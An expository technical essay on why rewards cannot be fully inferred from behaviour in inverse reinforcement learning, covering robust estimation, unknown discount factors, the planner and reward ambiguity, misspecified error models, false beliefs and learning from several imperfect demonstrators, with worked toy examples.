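When the observer can neither collect more data nor justify a restriction, the usual practice is to pick one reward that fits the observed behaviour and treat it as the truth. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) instead proposes choosing the answer with the smallest worst-case error over all the rewards that fit.

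In their example, an observer wants to know how strongly Alice prefers one driving policy to another. Her true rewards for passing a ball, a square and a triangle are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, which give a preference of 0.39. The observer has six pieces of feedback, such as demonstrations and comparisons of trajectories. The rewards that fit this feedback imply preferences from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust answer is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. Choosing an arbitrary reward that fits could give an error of up to 1.64.

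The guarantee is weak here because the range includes zero and the feedback does not establish which policy Alice prefers. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that some problems have no acceptable robust answer, and they treat the size of the worst error as a measure of how uninformative the feedback is. For the faulty switch, an observer who allows every value of Δ cannot rule out any probability between 0 and 100%, so the robust prediction is 50%, which the observer could have given without any data.

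Robust decisions can also guarantee some loss. Suppose that a helper must choose between A and B on behalf of the three-state agent after C closes, and that the rewards for A and B are either 0 and 0.9 or 0.9 and 0. Committing to one state risks losing 0.9 per step compared with the best choice. Tossing a coin at each step gives an expected loss of 0.45 per step whichever rewards are correct. If the two possibilities are equally likely, committing to either state also loses 0.45 per step on average, so the coin toss improves the worst case without changing the average.

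### When the agent changes with its environment

All the results for several environments assume that the agents share a reward and that the observer knows how each discounts the future. Real people may violate both assumptions. For example, a person who moves from a secure job to a precarious one may become less patient and start to want different things.

An unknown discount factor brings back much of the ambiguity. Suppose the second agent heads for B 68% of the time from both states. This behaviour fits both a discount factor of 0.5 with Δ = 1.54 and a discount factor of 0.8 with Δ = 6.2. The corresponding predictions for the faulty switch are 50% and 1.5%, respectively.

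A change in goals can mislead the observer even when the discount factors are known. Suppose that the original agent's state-only reward is 1.54 higher in B than in A, and that this difference is twice as large for the second agent, which has γ = 0.5. The second agent heads for B 82% of the time from both states, so the test for a common reward doesn't detect the change. But an observer who assumes a common reward calculates Δ = −0.39 and concludes that B is worth less than A.

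The inference also depends on what the agent believes. If the agent doesn't know that "switch" has stopped working in A, it will keep choosing "switch" 80% of the time whatever its reward is, and the observer would then infer Δ = 0.

Economists have relaxed some of these assumptions, in each case learning about one unknown by assuming more about another. According to Rawat and Rust, Abbring and Daljord (2020) showed that behaviour can identify the discount factor if people's beliefs are accurate and their rewards satisfy certain restrictions. Yao and colleagues (2024) showed that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify both the rewards and the discount factors. In a study of professional tennis players, Anderson and colleagues (2025) assumed that the server wants only to win the game, and inferred servers' beliefs about their chances from their choice of serve.

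Rolland and colleagues suggest observing a single expert whose environment changes over time, which avoids comparing different people. However, the person's goals may also change. If the observer allows the reward to be completely different in each environment, they can learn nothing about the first reward from the second policy.

An experimenter can at least test for lasting changes in the agent by restoring the original environment. If the agent no longer heads for B 80% of the time, it has changed, and the experimenter should not combine the policies. If the original behaviour returns, a lasting change is less likely, but the agent may still have had different goals in the altered environment.

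## A demonstrator who is not optimal

The methods described so far assume that the agent either always takes the best action or takes worse ones with probabilities given by a known formula. People fit neither description well. They procrastinate, misjudge risks and buy things they regret, and an observer who treats every such choice as a sign of what they want will get their goals wrong. If the observer does not know how a person's goals lead to their choices, both the goals and that link have to be inferred from the same behaviour.

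### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a pair of a planner p and a reward function R. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all the agent's skill, biases and habits. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that returns π whatever the reward is. The two-state agent that always switches in A and stays in B therefore has at least these explanations:

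| Planner | Reward in A | Reward in B | Where the agent is better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best action | 0 | 1 | B |
| Takes the worst action | 0 | −1 | A |
| Follows a fixed habit and ignores rewards | 0 | 0 | No difference |

The first two agents behave identically in every environment, because the best action for R is always the worst one for −R. Observing the agent in new environments therefore does not distinguish them, although it resolved much of the ambiguity when the planner was known. The third agent can be distinguished from the first if it has only a simple habit of switching in A. If someone swapped the effects of the two actions, that habit would persist, while the first agent would change its choice. But a planner can contain a different habit for each environment, and then the third agent matches the other two everywhere.

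All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so a forecaster doesn't need to choose between them, but someone who wants to help the agent does, because the first explanation is a reason to move it to B and the second is a reason to keep it in A. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the helper follows, some reward function makes the helper's loss at least half the largest loss possible under any policy and any reward function.

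The same ambiguity arises when someone manipulates a person's choices. Suppose a person buys a product only after seeing a manipulative advertisement. One compatible pair describes a rational buyer who wants the product after seeing the advertisement. Another describes a person who never wanted the product but whose planning the advertisement overrode. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding as putting people in a situation where their policy serves their reward badly, so an observer must know the reward to recognise overriding.

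### R and −R, L and −L

The sign of a Lagrangian never affects the equations of motion. The sign of a reward does matter for an agent known to maximise it, but it becomes ambiguous if the planner is unknown. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that responds to each reward as p would respond to its negative. Then −p with reward −R produces the same policy as p with reward R.

An outside influence can reveal the sign of L or of the reward, but only if the observer already knows the sign of the influence. Adding fx to −L instead of L reverses the extra acceleration. For an agent that favours high rewards and has a temperature of 1, the earlier bonus of 1.39 raises the probability of staying in A from 20% to 50%. If the agent has the opposite reward and favours low totals, the same bonus lowers the probability to 6%. But if the bonus enters this second agent's reward as −1.39, the agent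 behaves exactly like the first.

Physicists can fix the sign of L by convention, for instance by requiring positive kinetic energy, and the opposite choice would do no harm. A convention that agents maximise their rewards would also fix the sign of R. But R is supposed to represent what is good for the agent, so a helper that relied on a wrong convention would do harm.

### The simplicity argument

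Scientists often choose among theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, and a program needs only a few extra instructions to do this. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
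2. A short program can turn the policy into a trivial pair, such as the fixed habit with zero reward. Another trivial pair has a planner that looks only at the immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else. These pairs are therefore close to the simplest possible.
3. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also takes only a few instructions, so a sensible pair and its reversal have similar complexity.
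4. A sensible pair, one that fits human judgements about which choices are mistakes, is considerably more complex than the trivial ones.

The first three steps are proofs, provided that the programming language can express the basic operations briefly. Pairs of similar length can still have very different prior probabilities. If each extra bit of length halves a pair's prior probability, a difference of ten bits favours the shorter pair by about 1,000 to 1, and no later observation can change these odds, because both pairs predict the same behaviour. The proof doesn't establish which pair is shorter, because that depends on the language. A language with a built-in command for finding maxima but not minima might make the maximiser's pair shorter for no reason connected with the agent.

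The fourth step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair has to specify the size of this bias for each product, and the bias seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. However, the policy already includes the prices people pay after seeing each number, so the pair adds only which of those prices reflects what the product is worth to them.

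Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this extra information may be extensive, because judgements of rationality differ between cultures, between individuals and even within one person when the order of the questions changes. These differences show that the behaviour doesn't contain the information, but they don't show how many bits it would take to write down, which may be very few. If the shortest description of someone's behaviour is a program that applies a planner to a reward, the sensible pair is about as short as the policy, so by steps 1 and 2 it is roughly as short as the trivial pairs. For the two-state agent, the program "find the best action when B gives reward 1" can count as a maximiser with that reward or as an elaborate habit with no reward.

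The first three steps are enough to show that simplicity does not reliably select the right pair, so the fourth is needed only for the stronger claim that simplicity favours the wrong ones.

One objection is that a measure of simplicity should count running time as well as length, since the planner that looks only at immediate rewards has to run the whole policy once for every possible action. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the fixed habit avoids this extra computation, and so does the other trivial pair if the planner can read the program that computes the reward. Another proposal is to limit the complexity of only the planner or only the reward, but this fails because one half of each trivial pair is already as simple as possible.

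A third proposal is to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This excludes the trivial pairs, but an observer can still meet the requirement by dividing the states into two groups and using a different trivial pair in each. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that this combined pair may not be the simplest one that meets the requirement, but see no reason to think a sensible pair would be simpler. The requirement also does not separate R from −R, because reversing the signs barely changes the complexity of the planner or the reward.

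The observer could also look inside the agent. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and decides to call Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he has the better hand. In this situation the two rewards are exact negatives. An observer who could see her decision procedure could tell them apart, since one version calculates her chances of winning from the cards and calls if they are above half, while the other estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls if they are below half. But this works only if the observer knows what each part of the procedure represents. Variable names may be a guide in a program, but a human brain has no such labels.

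### Which errors an observer can tolerate

In practice, observers assume a particular planner and hope that it is close enough to the true one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* provides a test of whether it is. Let f be the assumed rule that turns rewards into policies and g the true one. If the agent's reward is R, the observer sees the policy g(R), finds a reward R′ with f(R′) = g(R), and takes R′ to be the agent's reward. The error in f is tolerable if R′ is always equivalent to R, f can produce every policy that g can, and the inferred reward would also be equivalent to the true one if f were correct.

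Two rewards may count as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order. The next table gives results for three common models. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value, calculated as if the agent will act optimally from the next step on. The maximum-entropy model is the soft-optimal agent, whose action values include the bonus for its own future randomness.

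| Assumed model | Tolerable errors if only the optimal policies matter | Tolerable errors if the whole ranking matters |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any true rule that gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest | A wrong temperature only |
| Maximum entropy | No simple description | A wrong temperature only |

The result for the Boltzmann model is the most encouraging, but it depends on the agent following that model. Suppose that the three-state agent, with rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1 in A, B and C, intends to go to C but slips 20% of the time, to A or B with equal probability. An observer who wrongly assumes the Boltzmann model still concludes that C is best, but also that A and B are equally good, and so cannot predict where the agent will go if C closes.

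Even confusing the two randomising models can reverse the inferred preference. For example, an agent might choose once between two rooms. The first has a single action with a reward of 1 per step, and the second has ten actions that all have a reward of 0. With a temperature of 1, a soft-optimal agent gets an entropy bonus of log 10, or 2.3, per step in the second room and nearly always goes there. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model infers that the second room gives more reward.

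The negative results for the discount factor and the transition probabilities are much more general. They use a distance between rewards that ranges from 0, when two rewards rank policies the same way, to 1. This distance is small exactly when optimising the wrong reward can do little harm. For all three models, even the slightest error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead to a distance of about 0.5 or more, which the paper regards as very large. The result for the discount factor has one mild exception, for environments where the agent's actions do not affect the next state.

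These are worst cases, and the two-state agent shows that the result depends heavily on which rewards the observer allows. If the temperature is 1 and the reward depends only on the state, an agent that heads for B 80% of the time has a reward that is higher in B than in A by 1.54 with a discount factor of 0.9, as before, and by 2.77 with a discount factor of 0.5. An observer who assumes 0.9 when the true value is 0.5 underestimates the preference by 44% but still concludes that the agent prefers B.

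If rewards can depend on the action, a far smaller error can reverse the conclusion. At a discount factor of 0.9, one reward that fits the same behaviour makes being in B worth 200 more than being in A, and offsets this with immediate rewards of up to about 200 in size. At a discount factor of 0.89, the log-odds of heading for B fall from 1.39 to 1.39 − 0.01 × 200 = −0.61, so the best policy for this reward is to head for A. The theorem covers such rewards, in which huge terms almost cancel. A small error matters less if the observer has good grounds for excluding them.

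Small errors in the observed policy can be just as damaging. An agent whose log-odds of heading for B are 0.01 heads there 50.25% of the time, and an agent with the opposite reward does so 49.75% of the time. The two policies are almost the same, but the rewards are as far apart as possible. The paper acknowledges that its proof relies on rewards very close to zero, and suggests considering only rewards above a minimum size.

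Researchers have also tried to make the assumed planner more realistic. According to the same paper, Evans and colleagues modelled agents whose preferences change as a reward gets closer in time, and Singh and colleagues modelled agents that are sensitive to risk. In experiments with several models from psychology, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrink as the model improves. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data, in a separate step from the reward, and reported significant practical difficulties.

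### False beliefs

A person may plan well but have false beliefs about what their actions will do. An observer who assumes that the person knows the true transition probabilities will mistake these false beliefs for a difference in preferences.

Suppose that the two-state agent prefers A by 1.54 but wrongly believes that "switch" keeps it where it is and "stay" moves it. To be in A, it chooses "switch" 80% of the time in A and "stay" 80% of the time in B. An agent that prefers B by 1.54 and understands its actions has the same policy, so the false belief has the same effect as reversing the sign of the reward.

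An agent that acted often would soon notice this mistake. Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. This is most plausible when people make the same decision repeatedly and see the results, and less plausible for rare events or choices whose consequences arrive years later. In their August 2026 review, Rawat and Rust call rational expectations a strong assumption. They point out that methods which learn from recorded transitions without an explicit model of the environment still rely on the assumption implicitly, because they treat what happened next as what the person expected.

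Without this assumption, there are too many unknowns. An observer of the two-state agent would have to infer four rewards, four believed transition probabilities and a discount factor from two choice frequencies.

Knowing some of these quantities helps with the others. Anderson and colleagues inferred tennis servers' beliefs by assuming that servers want only to win, and they attribute the servers' suboptimal play to distorted beliefs. Rawat and Rust report that Mu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about laboratory subjects, whose beliefs departed from Bayes' rule. But knowing the reward is not enough to distinguish false beliefs from poor planning. Chess programs can beat every human player, so people fail to find the best moves even when they know the rules and the aim. Rawat and Rust note that there has been little work on separating an inability to optimise from irrational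 beliefs.

Asking people what they believe can supply some of the missing information. Someone who pays 30 for insurance against a 1% chance of losing 1,000 may strongly dislike risk, since the average loss is only 10. Or they may be indifferent to risk and believe the chance is 3%, which would make 30 a fair price. If they put the chance at 1% when asked, dislike of risk is the better explanation. The distinction also affects predictions, because publishing the true risk would put off a buyer who had overestimated it but not one who dislikes risk.

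Asking people what they want can help in the same way. However, a person's policy includes what they say, so the theorem about planners and rewards also applies to their answers. The observer has to assume that people usually try to answer truthfully and that they know their own minds. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the second assumption often fails. The order of the questions can change how people describe their values, and some participants in a 1974 study changed their view of which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side.

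### Several imperfect demonstrators

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, published in May 2026, replaces a detailed model of human error with a single number for each demonstrator. The observer declares an upper bound ε on how far that demonstrator's total reward falls short of the best possible, then keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator's shortfall is within their bound.

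The two-state agent shows how a bound works. Suppose that it starts in A, heads for B 80% of the time and has a discount factor of 0.9. Let its rewards depend only on the state, be non-negative and add up to 1, and let r be the reward in B minus the reward in A. The agent spends 72% of its discounted time in B, compared with 90% if it always headed there. Its shortfall is 0.18r if it prefers B and 0.72|r| if it prefers A.

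| Declared bound | Values of r that remain |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.14 to 0.56 |
| 0.18 | −0.25 to 1 |
| 0.72 | −1 to 1 |

If the true value of r is 1, a bound of 0.10 is too strict and excludes it. A bound of 0.18 keeps it and excludes any strong preference for A. An observer who allows for the possibility that the agent does the opposite of what it wants needs a bound of 0.72, which excludes nothing. Choosing a bound therefore means making an assumption about the planner that cannot be inferred from behaviour.

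The guarantees assume that no declared bound excludes a reward the observer is trying to recover. Adding demonstrators can then only narrow the set of possible rewards. One theorem limits the remaining error when some weighted average of the demonstrators visits states and takes actions about as often as an optimal agent would. Another doesn't require any demonstrator to be nearly optimal, provided that together they cover enough of the task. Each reward that would make optimal behaviour look poor must be ruled out by at least one demonstrator's bound, so the bounds must be close to the demonstrators' actual shortfalls.

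The experiments tested both cases on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that lead from one square to another. Demonstrators knew the correct action at some portals and otherwise took the best route that ignored them. The method was compared with a maximum-entropy method, and the error is the shortfall of the truly optimal policy under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps:

| Demonstrators | Method | Error with 1 demonstrator | Error with 20 |
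|---|---|---|---|
| Each new one knows one more portal | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second case is more impressive because every demonstrator performs poorly. Most demonstrators ignore any given portal, so the maximum-entropy method, which pools their data, learns to reward ignoring it.

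In a second experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to judge answers to arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. The trained model rated the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32%, worse than the 50% expected from a constant reward.

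In both experiments, the researchers created the demonstrators and knew what each one could do. The paper acknowledges that the bounds may be unknown in practice, and suggests starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on separate data. That check needs an independent measure of good performance, which is hard to find if the aim is to discover what people want.

### What an assumption about error has to supply

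Inferring the demonstrator's reward requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a belief about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, that observation alone cannot justify. They argue that people must share many such assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

An assumption of this kind need not describe every bias. The result for the Boltzmann model shows that, for some purposes, it is enough to assume that people take the best action most often. But people sometimes make the same mistake most of the time. Suppose someone buys nicotine patches every morning and smokes on four evenings out of five. An observer who relies on the most common evening choice concludes that this person is better off smoking in the evening and must treat the patches as a mistake. Another observer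 takes the patches as evidence of what the person wants and treats the smoking as the mistake. Both can predict this behaviour equally well, so an observer deciding whether to help the person quit needs an assumption about which choice is the mistake.
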